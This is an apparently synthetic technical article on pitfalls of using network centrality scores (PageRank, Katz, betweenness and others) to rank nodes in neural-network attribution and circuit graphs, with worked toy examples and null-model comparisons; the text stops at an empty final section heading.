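# Pitfalls of graph centrality scores in neural network attribution and circuit graphs

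## The graphs and the scores computed on them

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network turns an input into an output by studying its internal parts. Researchers often present their findings as a graph of nodes joined by edges. A node may stand for a neuron, an input word or a learned internal feature. An edge represents how strongly one node influences another, or how often the two are active together. These graphs tend to be too large to read, so researchers rank the nodes by centrality scores, which are meant to measure each node's importance. Most of these scores come from the study of social networks and the web. A high score can mean that a node matters to the network's behaviour, but it can also result from how the researcher built the graph.

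Most of these networks are transformer language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers at each token separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. At the end, the model assigns a score, called a logit, to every possible next token.

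### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Single neurons make poor nodes, because most of them respond to many unrelated concepts. The likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe the usual remedy, which is to train a small auxiliary network on the model's activations. Given activations $h$ from one place in the model, it computes

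$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}.$$

Here $z$ is a list of numbers, often at least 32 times as long as $h$, and nearly all its entries are zero. Each entry is a feature, which corresponds to a direction in the model's activity and often to a concept that a person can recognize from the texts on which the feature is most active. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs the activations it reads. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so its features can replace a step of the computation. A cross-layer transcoder reads at one layer and contributes to the predicted outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs.

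### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph describes how a model produced one output on one prompt. The standard method comes from Anthropic's paper *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). One of its examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG".

The method first replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, the modified model's top next-token prediction matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's error on the given prompt back in at every layer and token position. They also freeze the attention patterns (which tokens each head attends to, and how strongly) and the normalization factors at their values from the original run. The resulting "local replacement model" reproduces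 the original output exactly on that prompt, and its features have linear direct effects on one another.

The graph of this replacement model has four types of node:

- Token embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens at the start. Edges only leave them.
- Features, with one node for each active feature at each token position. Edges enter and leave them.
- Reconstruction errors, the parts of the MLP outputs that the transcoder missed. Edges only leave them.
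- Output logits, the candidate next tokens. Edges only enter them.

The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the linear weight between the two. That linear weight adds up every route from the source to the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A feature with activation 4 and a linear weight of 0.5 to some target thus contributes 2 to it. The sum of a feature's incoming edges is its input before the activation threshold, so the edges split up its activity without remainder.

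Some properties of the nodes therefore follow only from how the graph is built. For example, an error node has no incoming edges, whatever the model did, because the method doesn't explain where the error came from. The edge weights are also specific to the prompt, since they include the activation $a_s$. For this reason, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, writing on the interpretability site Neuronpedia, call attribution graphs "execution traces". Such a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

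Freezing attention creates a larger problem. The graph shows what information attention moved from one token to another, but it omits the edges that would explain why the model moved it, and no centrality score can make up for missing edges. In the acronym example, the word "National" has minimal influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main role is to steer attention, which the graph leaves out. They give a clearer example with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as correct, because that step ran through attention.

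The graphs are large even for short prompts. In the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 features were active per token. A 20-token prompt would have 4,700 feature nodes, which form about 11 million pairs. Edges run only from earlier to later layers and never to an earlier token, which rules out roughly half the pairs and leaves about five million possible edges. Researchers prune the graph before they look at it, usually with the influence score, which estimates each node's effect on the output over all paths.

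Other papers apply the recipe to new settings with small changes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that read images as well as text, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses nearly the same definition of nodes and edges. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts it to an image-generating diffusion model and reports the graph sizes. For targets in the image part of the model, the median graph has 10,356 nodes when every position has its own copy of a feature. Merging the copies leaves about 900 to 1,000 nodes with 270,000 to 410,000 edges, but merging can hide effects that cancel between positions. A thousand nodes form just under 500,000 pairs, so more than half of all pairs have an edge. In a graph this dense, counting each node's edges distinguishes the nodes poorly unless the weak edges are removed first.

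### Circuit graphs over attention heads and MLPs

An older kind of graph uses the model's own components as nodes. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines a circuit as a set of nodes and edges in the model's computation graph, where the nodes are typically attention heads and whole MLPs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of reasoning models, adds one node for the input and one for the output. The architecture fixes the edges in advance, because the residual stream carries each component's output to every later component. GPT-2 Small has on the order of 10,000 edges, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026). Researchers must still determine which of these edges matter for a given task.

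Researchers use activation patching to measure how much an edge affects the model's output. They take a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary", and a second version with changed names. They run the model on the first sentence but give one edge the value it had on the second, then measure how much the output changes. The choice of the second sentence matters because, as Mueller and colleagues note, replacing a name with a random one changes the task from producing the correct name to choosing between the correct name and a random one.

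Patching needs one run of the model per edge. Edge attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate from the gradient:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = \left(a_u^{corr} - a_u^{clean}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial\, \text{input}_v}.$$

The first factor is the difference in the source's output between the changed and the original sentence. The second is the sensitivity of the output measure $m$ to the destination's input. A few forward and backward passes give the scores of all edges at once, but these scores are linear approximations. A common variant uses integrated gradients, which collects the gradient at several points between the two sentences. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes this variant as more accurate.

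The researcher then keeps the highest-scoring edges and tests whether they suffice. The test is to ablate everything outside the circuit, which according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, means replacing it with zero, an average value or a value from another input. Mueller and colleagues measure the result as faithfulness:

$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

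Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the circuit, $\mathcal{N}$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means the circuit alone matches the full model's result on the task.

An edge weight in an attribution graph is the effect of a node on its neighbour, while an edge score in a circuit graph estimates the edge's effect on the final output. The same centrality formula therefore measures different things on the two graphs. For example, *Beyond Patching* scores each component by summing the absolute scores of all edges that touch it. On a circuit graph, that sum arguably measures the component's importance for the task. On an attribution graph, it would measure how strongly a node affects its neighbours and is affected by them, whether or not those effects reach the output.

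### Co-occurrence graphs

The edges in a co-occurrence graph are statistical. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) builds one from textbooks. A feature $v$ counts as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there exceeds a feature-specific threshold $\theta_v$. The weight of the edge between two features is the number of sentences (or paragraphs or chapters) in which both are present, and each feature keeps only its strongest neighbours.

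*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) uses conditional frequencies instead, with a cutoff of 0.9 for how consistently a more specific feature and a more general one are active together. It first discards features active on fewer than 20 of 500,000 samples, because their frequencies are unreliable. The same procedure normally produces an empty graph for another type of SAE, whose training discourages similar features from being active together. Nodes can also be tokens. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) builds a separate graph for each SAE feature, linking tokens that appear together near the feature's strong activations.

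An edge based on co-occurrence does not show that one feature acts on the other. Two features may be active on the same sentences because the same words trigger both, and switching one off may leave the other unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues point out that methods based on co-occurrence also miss a causal link when one feature consistently prevents another from activating, because the two never appear together.

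### The standard scores

In the formulas, $a_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge runs from node $i$ to node $j$ and 0 otherwise, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of that edge, and $n$ is the number of nodes. In an undirected graph, such as most co-occurrence graphs, every edge counts in both directions. The formulas for eigenvector centrality, Katz centrality, PageRank and betweenness follow *Axioms for Centrality* (Boldi and Vigna, 2013), which reviews the classic scores.

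Degree is the number of a node's edges. In a directed graph it divides into in-degree and out-degree:

$$d_i^{in} = \sum_j a_{ji}, \qquad d_i^{out} = \sum_j a_{ij}.$$

Strength is the weighted version. Since attribution weights can be negative, one usually adds up absolute values:

$$s_i = \sum_j \left(|w_{ij}| + |w_{ji}|\right).$$

Both scores measure a node's importance by the number or strength of its contacts. A hub is a node with a degree, or another centrality score, far above that of most other nodes. Boldi and Vigna compare in-degree to a majority vote, and add that it is easy to inflate but sometimes does better than more sophisticated scores.

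Eigenvector centrality counts a contact for more if the contact is itself important. The score $x_i$ of a node is proportional to the sum of the scores of the nodes that point to it:

$$\lambda x_i = \sum_j a_{ji} x_j,$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of the $a_{ij}$. One way to compute it is to give every node the same score, replace each score with the sum of its predecessors' scores, rescale, and repeat until the numbers settle. Boldi and Vigna warn that this misbehaves on graphs where some nodes cannot reach others. Attribution and circuit graphs are an extreme case, because their edges never form a loop. After as many rounds as the longest path has edges, plus one, every score is zero.

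Katz centrality avoids this by giving each node a base score and counting all paths that lead into it, with long paths discounted:

$$k_i = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t \, N_t(i),$$

where $N_t(i)$ is the number of paths of length $t$ that end at $i$ and $\beta$ is a discount factor, small enough for the sum to be finite. In a graph without loops the sum stops by itself.

PageRank, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages, is closely related:

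$$p_i = \alpha \sum_{j \to i} \frac{p_j}{d_j^{out}} + \frac{1-\alpha}{n}.$$

The sum runs over the nodes $j$ that point to $i$, and $\alpha$, often 0.85, is a damping factor that acts as the discount. Boldi and Vigna show that Katz centrality and PageRank differ only in a constant factor and the division by $d_j^{out}$. Because of that division, a node with a hundred successors passes each of them a hundredth of its discounted score under PageRank, rather than the full discounted score it passes under Katz centrality. The influence score of circuit tracing belongs to the same family but normalizes over a node's inputs.

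Betweenness is built on a different idea, that a node is important if it lies on the shortest paths between others:

$$b_i = \sum_{j \neq i \neq k} \frac{\sigma_{jk}(i)}{\sigma_{jk}}.$$

Here $\sigma_{jk}$ is the number of shortest paths from $j$ to $k$, and $\sigma_{jk}(i)$ is the number of those that pass through $i$. Shvydun (2025), in *Zoo of Centralities*, a catalogue of more than 400 scores, warns that shortest-path algorithms treat a weight as a length, so a researcher whose weights measure strength has to invert them first. Otherwise the strongest connections count as the longest. Signals in a neural network may not travel mainly along short paths, however. In an attribution graph, the effects travel along every path at once and add up at the target.

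### A worked example

A toy attribution graph has a token embedding $x$, three features $f$, $g$ and $h$, and an output $y$. Edges of weight 2 run from $x$ to $f$ and from $f$ to both $g$ and $h$, and an edge of weight 3 runs directly from $x$ to $y$. Feature $g$ raises the output by 2 and $h$ lowers it by 2, so the output is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3.

This PageRank calculation ignores the weights and sets $\alpha$ to 0.85. Every node starts with 0.15/5 = 0.03. Nothing points to $x$, so it stays at 0.03. It passes half of its score along each of its two outgoing edges, so $f$ scores 0.03 + 0.85 × 0.015 = 0.043. Feature $f$ also splits its score in two, so $g$ and $h$ each score 0.03 + 0.85 × 0.021 = 0.048. The output $y$ receives half of the score of $x$ and all of the scores of $g$ and $h$, so it scores 0.03 + 0.85 × (0.015 + 0.048 + 0.048) = 0.125. The scores do not sum to one because $y$ has no outgoing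 edge. The common correction for this changes their scale but not their order.

| Node | In-degree | Out-degree | Strength | Betweenness | PageRank | PageRank with arrows reversed | Change in output if set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ (embedding) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.120 | −3 |
| $f$ (feature) | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0.043 | 0.095 | 0 |
| $g$ (feature) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.039 | −2 |
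| $h$ (feature) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.039 | +2 |
| $y$ (output) | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.030 | – |

Among the three features, $f$ has the most edges, the greatest strength and the highest betweenness. PageRank ranks it last when run along the arrows and first when run against them, from output to input. Both directions are legitimate, but they measure different things. The forward version gives high scores to nodes that receive a lot, while the reversed version gives them to nodes that feed into many others, which is closer to what someone explaining the output would want.

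Yet setting $f$ to zero does not change the output, because it switches off both $g$ and $h$, and their effects cancel. If the edge from $h$ to the output had the weight +2 instead of −2, setting $f$ to zero would lower the output by 4. The other scores in $f$'s row would stay the same, because none of them uses the sign of an edge. The exact cancellation is contrived, and effects in a real model would more often cancel only in part.

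### Structural and causal importance

The first six numerical columns of the table measure structural importance, which depends only on the graph. The last column measures causal importance, which is the change in the output if someone alters the node. Researchers who explain a model's behaviour generally want causal importance. Hanna and colleagues call a feature's causal importance its total effect, and define it as the change in the model's performance if the feature were set to zero.

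Structural scores are based on different definitions of importance. Boldi and Vigna trace this to an observation by Linton Freeman, the sociologist who formalized several of the scores. All of them start from the intuition that the centre of a star (one node connected to all the others, with no further edges) is its most important node. But that node has the highest degree, lies on the most shortest paths, and has the largest eigenvector score. *A Generic Axiomatic Characterization of Centrality Measures in Social Network* (2017) works through a five-node example in which one node leads on four scores. On less regular graphs these properties belong to different nodes, and the star example doesn't show which property should define importance. Shvydun calls the definition of centrality an "ill-posed problem", since a node's importance depends on the process that runs on the network as well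 as on the network's structure.

*The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from outside neural networks. Mathlib is a library of mathematics written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. Its dependency graph has 308,129 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) as nodes and 8.4 million edges. The rule that everything is equal to itself ranks second by in-degree, with 69,580 citations, while the Chinese Remainder Theorem is not in the top 100. Part of the reason is that the compiler inserts 74.2% of all edges automatically. The ranking correctly reflects that a very large number of proofs would fail without that rule, but it is a poor guide to which results are mathematically interesting. A feature that supports nearly everything a language model writes could likewise rank high on a graph and explain little about a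 particular answer.

One family of scores looks much like an ablation. Shvydun describes vitality scores, which have the form

$$C(i) = f(G) - f(G_i),$$

where $G_i$ is the graph without node $i$ and $f$ is some property of the graph, such as how well connected it is. An ablation also compares a system with and without one part. But a vitality score removes the node from the graph and recomputes a property of the graph, whereas an ablation changes the node in the model and runs the model again. If the graph lacks the attention effects that the node depends on, only the ablation can pick them up, and only if the experimenter lets attention respond to the change.

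Causal importance is also ambiguous. The size of the effect depends on the replacement value and the output measure. The sign matters too, since in the toy graph $g$ helps the output and $h$ hurts it by the same amount. Mueller and colleagues found that earlier work had used "faithfulness" for two aims, finding the components that improve performance and finding those with any strong effect, and they introduced a separate measure for each. Ameisen and colleagues add that when several mechanisms work in parallel, a part that contributes to the output may not be strictly necessary for it, so removing it can understate its role. Ablation is also slow because it takes one model run per node, while a single computation on a graph the researcher already has gives centrality scores for all nodes.

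## What the mathematics says about degree, depth and graph size

Short derivations show which graph properties affect several standard centrality scores. On undirected graphs, such as co-occurrence graphs, these scores tend to vary with a node's degree. On attribution and circuit graphs, they can also vary with the node's layer, the number of deleted edges, and the number of nodes in the graph.

### Random walks and degree

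Imagine a walker on a connected undirected graph who leaves each node along one of its edges, chosen at random. In the long run, the walker spends a share

$$p_i = \frac{d_i}{2m}$$

of the time at node $i$, where $d_i$ is the node's degree and $m$ is the number of edges in the graph. To check this, suppose that the walker is at each node with exactly these probabilities. A node $j$ then passes $\frac{d_j}{2m} \cdot \frac{1}{d_j} = \frac{1}{2m}$ along each of its edges, so every edge carries the same amount in both directions. Node $i$ has $d_i$ edges and receives $d_i/2m$, which is what it had before the step. A node with 40 edges therefore gets ten times as many visits as a node with four, wherever the two are in the graph. *Random walks and diffusion on networks* (2016) gives the general result: strength alone determines these shares, whatever the rest of the network looks like, and in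 an unweighted network strength is the same as degree.

PageRank adds random jumps to this walk, which weakens the link to degree but doesn't remove it. Grolmusz (2012), in *A Note on the PageRank of Undirected Graphs*, corrects the common claim that PageRank on an undirected graph is simply proportional to degree. With jumps that land on all nodes equally often, this is exactly true only if all nodes have the same degree. For other graphs Grolmusz proves the bounds

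$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,\lVert u-f \rVert \;\le\; \lVert \pi-f \rVert \;\le\; \lVert u-f \rVert,$$

where $\pi$ is the list of PageRank scores, $f$ the list of degree shares $d_i/2m$, and $u$ a list that gives every node $1/n$. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. With the usual $\alpha$ of 0.85, the fraction on the left is about 0.08.

The upper bound guarantees only that PageRank is no further from degree than a list of equal scores would be, but the gap can be as small as the lower bound allows. In a star with one hub and four other nodes, the hub has a degree share of 0.5 and a PageRank of 0.476, while an equal share would be 0.2. On a co-occurrence graph, PageRank may therefore add little to a count of how many other features each feature appears with, so a plain degree ranking is the obvious baseline.

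Katz centrality follows degree for a different reason. Written out, the score is

$$k_i = 1 + \beta\, d_i^{in} + \beta^2 N_2(i) + \beta^3 N_3(i) + \dots$$

Subtracting 1 from every score and dividing by $\beta$ doesn't change the ranking, and it leaves $d_i^{in}$ plus terms that shrink with $\beta$. When $\beta$ is small enough, in-degree alone decides the order, except among nodes with equal in-degree. Benzi and Klymko (2013) prove this for a wide class of scores that count paths in *On the limiting behavior of parameter-dependent network centrality measures*. They also show that on strongly connected graphs, where every node can reach every other, the ranking approaches that of eigenvector centrality as $\beta$ approaches its upper limit of $1/\lambda$.

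In practice, the score ranks nodes much as degree does over a wide range of $\beta$. *Comparing Probabilistic Influence-Spreading Centralities to Commonly-Used Centrality Measures* (2026) cites numerical experiments on the version of the score that counts outgoing paths. The score's rankings were very close to those of out-degree for any $\beta$ below $0.5/\lambda$, and very close to those of eigenvector centrality above $0.9/\lambda$.

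### Eigenvector centrality and a single hub

Eigenvector centrality takes the whole graph into account, but one hub can dominate it. Martin, Zhang and Newman (2014), in *Localization and centrality in networks*, analyse a random graph whose nodes have $c$ neighbours on average, to which they add one hub with about $d$ neighbours. Two eigenvalues compete to be the largest. The random graph as a whole contributes one of $c+1$, and the hub contributes one of $d/\sqrt{d-c}$. The scores come from the eigenvector that belongs to the larger of the two, and the hub's is larger when

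$$d > c(c+1).$$

Their example has a million nodes and a mean degree of 10, so the critical value is 110. With 70 neighbours, the hub scores only modestly higher than other nodes. With 120, by their formulas, the hub has 45% of the total (measured in squared scores), and the average score of the other nodes falls from about 0.001 to about 0.000008. This happens because the hub's high score raises its neighbours' scores, which in turn raise the hub's. The ranking still identifies the hub correctly, but it becomes a poor guide to the other nodes.

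Martin and colleagues propose to break the loop by calculating each neighbour's score as if the node itself were absent. Pastor-Satorras and Castellano (2015), in *Distinct types of eigenvector localization in networks*, find that this corrected score avoids the extreme concentration on one hub but still puts much of its weight on a small part of the network. They study networks in which the share of nodes with degree $q$ falls as $q^{-\gamma}$. For $\gamma$ above 2.5, ordinary eigenvector centrality concentrates on the largest hub. Below 2.5, it is roughly proportional to degree, so it adds almost nothing to a count of edges.

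These results are for randomly wired graphs, and co-occurrence graphs are not random, but they suggest that thresholding can make a hub dominate the ranking of features when it did not before. In a graph of 1,000 nodes with a mean degree of 50, a hub would need more than 2,550 neighbours to dominate the ranking, which is impossible. If a researcher removes weak edges until the mean degree is 10, a hub needs only 111.

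### Depth in graphs without loops

Eigenvector centrality fails on attribution graphs because they have no loops, which makes every eigenvalue zero. Listing the nodes by layer makes every edge point forward, so the matrix of the $a_{ij}$ has non-zero entries only above its diagonal. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are its diagonal entries, which are all zero. *A Continuous Multi-Component Measure of Directed Acyclicity (DAG-ness)* (2026) gives the equivalent statement that a directed graph is acyclic (free of loops) exactly when some power of its matrix is zero.

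With $\lambda = 0$, the eigenvector centrality equation requires the scores of every node's predecessors to sum to zero. If no score is negative, every node with an outgoing edge must then score zero, but the equation does not determine the output nodes' scores. *Centralities in complex networks* (Bovet and Makse, 2021) and *UniqueRank* (Cai, Miller and colleagues, 2025) both give the score as zero for every node in such a graph. A researcher can force a ranking by ignoring edge direction, but this brings back the problem with hubs.

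Katz centrality still works, with any value of $\beta$. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) uses $\beta = 1$ by default when the largest eigenvalue is below 1, as it always is here. That setting counts long paths as much as short ones. Its effect is easiest to see in a graph of four nodes, A, B, C and D, in that order, with all six possible forward edges:

| Node | In-degree | Out-degree | Katz ($\beta = 1$) | PageRank ($\alpha = 0.85$) | Betweenness |
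|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.038 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.048 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.069 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 8 | 0.127 | 0 |

The nodes differ only in their position, yet the Katz score doubles at every step, or grows by a factor of $1+\beta$ for a general $\beta$. PageRank also rises along the order, and a similar effect favours old papers in citation networks. Reversing the arrows would put A first on both scores. In any acyclic graph, the Katz ranking approaches an order by in-degree when $\beta$ is small. When $\beta$ is very large, the longest paths dominate the score, so the ranking approaches an order by depth, the length of the longest path into each node. It never approaches a useful eigenvector ranking.

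Real graphs lack some of the possible edges, but a node's place in the order still limits how many it can have. Karrer and Newman (2009), in *Random graph models for directed acyclic networks*, point out that the node at one end of the order can have no outgoing edges and the node at the other end no incoming ones. Their examples include feed-forward neural networks. In a transformer, token position adds a second limit, because no edge leads to an earlier token.

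Suppose a model has 18 layers, the prompt has 10 tokens, and 20 features are active at each layer and token. Leaving aside embeddings, errors and outputs, a feature in layer $\ell$ at token $t$ has at most $20(\ell-1)t$ incoming edges and $20(18-\ell)(11-t)$ outgoing ones:

| Feature | Possible incoming edges | Possible outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, token 1 | 0 | 3,400 |
| Layer 1, token 10 | 0 | 340 |
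| Layer 9, token 5 | 800 | 1,080 |
| Layer 18, token 10 | 3,400 | 0 |

One of the two features in layer 1 could have ten times as many edges as the other, regardless of the concepts they represent. Ranking by out-degree favours early layers and early tokens, while ranking by in-degree favours late layers and late tokens.

Depth can also affect edge weights. For cross-layer transcoders, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* adds up a feature's effects on a target through all the layers the feature writes to. An edge weight can have ten terms if the source is ten layers before the target, but only one if it is one layer before. Edges of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable, though more terms do not guarantee a larger weight because they may cancel.

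Nodes near the middle of a graph can have higher betweenness than nodes near the ends. The node at position $i$ of $n$ can lie only on paths from the $i-1$ nodes before it to the $n-i$ nodes after it, so it can lie between at most $(i-1)(n-i)$ pairs. In a chain of 101 nodes, the second node lies between 99 pairs and the middle node between 2,500.

### Betweenness and deleted edges

In the four-node graph above, betweenness is zero everywhere. When two nodes share a direct edge, that edge is the shortest path in an unweighted graph, and no third node lies on it. Bovet and Makse give a more general rule. For a given pair of nodes, the contributions to the betweenness of all the nodes between them add up to the distance minus one. Summed over all pairs in which the first node can reach the second, this gives

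$$\sum_i b_i = \sum_{j \to \dots \to k} \left(\text{dist}(j,k) - 1\right).$$

Only pairs of nodes without a direct edge contribute to unweighted betweenness. An unpruned attribution graph probably has few such pairs, because the linear weight between two features is rarely exactly zero. Unweighted betweenness therefore becomes informative only after someone removes edges, and the choice of which edges to remove then determines the scores.

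Deleting two edges from A shows how this happens. B and C both start with a score of 0. After the edge from A to D is deleted, the shortest paths from A to D run through either B or C, so each scores 0.5. If the edge from A to C is also deleted, A can reach C and D only through B, so B scores 2 and C scores 0, the largest difference between any two nodes in the graph. Neither deletion removed an edge attached to B, and each raised the total score by exactly one.

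The score is still meaningful if the deleted edges carried almost no effect, because nearly everything A contributes then does pass through B. But if the weight of the edge from A to C is close to the cutoff, a small change in the cutoff determines whether B and C have tied or very different scores.

Keeping all edges and using their weights avoids the cutoff, but Shvydun's warning about weights and lengths then applies to common software. NetworkX, a Python library for network analysis, treats weights as distances. So does the R version of igraph, another widely used library, according to its manual page *Vertex and edge betweenness centrality*. It does this by default whenever the edges have a weight attribute, so a researcher can reverse the meaning of the attributions without noticing.

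For example, suppose the direct edge from A to D has a weight of 10 and the edges from A to B and from B to D each have a weight of 1. The software treats weights as lengths, so the shortest path from A to D goes through B, with a length of 2 instead of 10. B therefore scores 1, even though it lies on the weaker path. In the forum thread *Help seeking on calculating betweenness centrality with valued ties*, an igraph user had a network in which every shortest path was a single edge, so all scores were zero despite the weights.

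Inverting the weights makes stronger edges shorter, but the choice of formula can change which path is shortest. With $1/w$, the length of a path is the sum of the inverted weights. With $-\log w$, for weights between 0 and 1, the shortest path is the one with the largest product of weights, which suits a graph where effects multiply along a path. NetworkX requires weights above zero, so negative attributions also have to be converted, and taking absolute values discards their sign. Attributions are rarely whole numbers, and according to the NetworkX documentation, the algorithm may give wrong results for fractional weights. The workaround given there is to multiply the weights by a large constant and round.

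### The number of nodes

PageRank scores normally sum to one, so the average score in a graph of $n$ nodes is $1/n$. If a researcher treats two separate, identical copies of a graph as one graph, every score halves, although nothing has changed within either copy. Berberich, Bedathur and colleagues (2007) give a smaller example in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, where adding two nodes that have no bearing on the existing ones lowers the top score from 0.4160 to 0.3115.

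Average PageRank falls as a graph grows, which complicates comparisons of maximum PageRank between graphs. Some studies of retrieval rely on such comparisons. Attribution graphs vary widely in size. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that pruning typically reduces graphs of 600 to 5,000 features to between 200 and 700. The average PageRank would be between 0.0002 and 0.0017 before pruning, and between 0.0014 and 0.005 after it. Practical limits also affect graph size. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which studies how language models prepare for words they have yet to write, computes edges for only the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs fit poorly in memory.

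Berberich and colleagues correct for size by dividing every score by the lowest possible score in the graph, that of a node with no incoming edges. This removes the effect of adding unrelated nodes, so the top node in their example scores 2.4781 both before and after the addition. The corrected maximum can still depend on graph size. In a star of $n$ nodes whose outer nodes all point to the centre, the corrected score of the centre is $1 + 0.85(n-1)$, which is 4.4 for five nodes and about 85 for a hundred. The uncorrected score changes little, from 0.52 to 0.46. Neither version makes the maxima of small and large graphs comparable in general.

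Raw betweenness also grows with the size of the graph. NetworkX can divide it by $(n-1)(n-2)$, the number of ordered pairs that a node could lie between in a directed graph. In a graph without cycles, a node can lie between at most about a quarter of these pairs, and nodes near either end can lie between far fewer, so correcting for size does not remove the bias towards middle layers.

### Comparison with null models

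A common remedy is to compare each node's score with the scores it gets in randomized graphs. Such a null model keeps the properties that the researcher wants to discount and randomizes the rest. The usual one preserves each node's in-degree and out-degree. To build it, the researcher repeatedly picks two edges, say from A to B and from C to D, and replaces them with edges from A to D and from C to B. After many swaps, the wiring is otherwise random.

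*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) applies the idea to models of gene activity. To test whether the models' attributions match known gene regulation better than the network's degrees alone would explain, it generates 999 rewired networks and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{r : v_r \ge v_{obs}\}}{1000},$$

where $v_{obs}$ is the result on the real network and $v_r$ the result on rewired network $r$. The smallest possible value is 0.001. One could apply the same formula to the centrality of each node in an attribution graph, but with 1,000 nodes, about one would reach 0.001 by chance. A claim about individual nodes would need more randomized graphs and a correction for the number of tests.

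The result can depend on the choice of null model. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) studies artificial networks wired according to a map of real neurons. The biological wiring seemed to have an advantage over random graphs that matched it only in global statistics. The advantage disappeared against graphs that also preserved every node's degree, and this held across five rewired graphs with three training runs each.

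But ordinary swaps do not suit graphs with layers. If A, B, C and D are in layers 1 to 4, the swap described above creates an edge from C in layer 3 back to B in layer 2, which no real attribution graph could contain. Karrer and Newman's model avoids this by keeping the order of the nodes as well as their degrees. In their convention, edges run from later nodes to earlier ones, so the algorithm takes the nodes in order and joins each one's outgoing edge ends to randomly chosen free incoming ends at earlier nodes. Its running time is proportional to the number of edges. For a neural network, one would reverse the direction and forbid edges within a layer or to an earlier token.

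*People, Places & Things* (2026), a study of research programmes as networks, describes a possible bias in its comparison of a real citation network with 100 randomized graphs. The randomized graphs preserve degrees but only partly preserve chronological order, so they can contain more loops than the real network. Removing the loops may therefore delete more edges from the randomized graphs than from the real network, which would make the real network's patterns look more exceptional than they are.

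A layer-preserving null model controls for depth instead of degree. It keeps the number of edges between each pair of layers but randomizes which nodes they join, so it shows whether a feature stands out among features at the same depth. Ranking features only within their own layer is a simpler version.

The four-node graph illustrates the limits of both kinds. With all six edges present, no swap is possible because every allowed edge already exists, so null models of this kind are of little use on very dense graphs unless they also shuffle the weights. After both deletions, still only one graph has the same order and degrees if repeated edges are not allowed. B's betweenness of 2 then follows entirely from the degrees, and B would not look unusual in a degree-preserving comparison, even though every path from A passes through it.

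### Degree as a real signal

That example supports an objection to the whole approach, which is that degree may be part of what makes a node important. Bovet and Makse describe hubs as essential to the dynamics of many real networks, such as the people who infect unusually many others in an epidemic. Cai and colleagues cite several studies in which removing high-degree nodes disrupted a network much more than removing random ones. Li and colleagues report that the hubs in the Mathlib graph include central mathematical concepts, such as the real numbers and topological spaces, as well as the technical rules that the compiler inserts.

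Evidence from node removal is partly circular when the measure of disruption comes from the graph itself. Cai and colleagues, for instance, use network efficiency, the sum of $1/\text{distance}$ over all pairs of nodes. Removing a node with many edges tends to lengthen many paths, so this measure builds in some relation between degree and disruption. Cai and colleagues also point out that another node may take over the removed node's role, which a count of edges cannot show.

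Still, a feature with many strong outgoing edges in an attribution graph does directly affect many other features, and a feature in a late layer may matter because it acts directly on the output. A null model that holds degree or depth fixed removes these real differences along with the artefacts. It can show whether a feature's score is higher than its degree and layer would predict, but ablations are needed to test whether degree and layer themselves reflect importance. If degree and layer alone predict the effects of ablation as well as a more elaborate score does, the elaborate score adds nothing for this purpose, but the degree ranking may still be useful.

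## How circuit tracing's influence score is normalized

Researchers usually prune an attribution graph by influence score before they look at it, so the score determines which nodes they see. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues also use it to choose which nodes to trace further back. The score works on graphs without loops and counts indirect effects, so it suits attribution graphs better than most standard scores. But its calculation starts by rescaling every edge weight, and the choice of rescaling can change the ranking of the nodes.

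### The algorithm step by step

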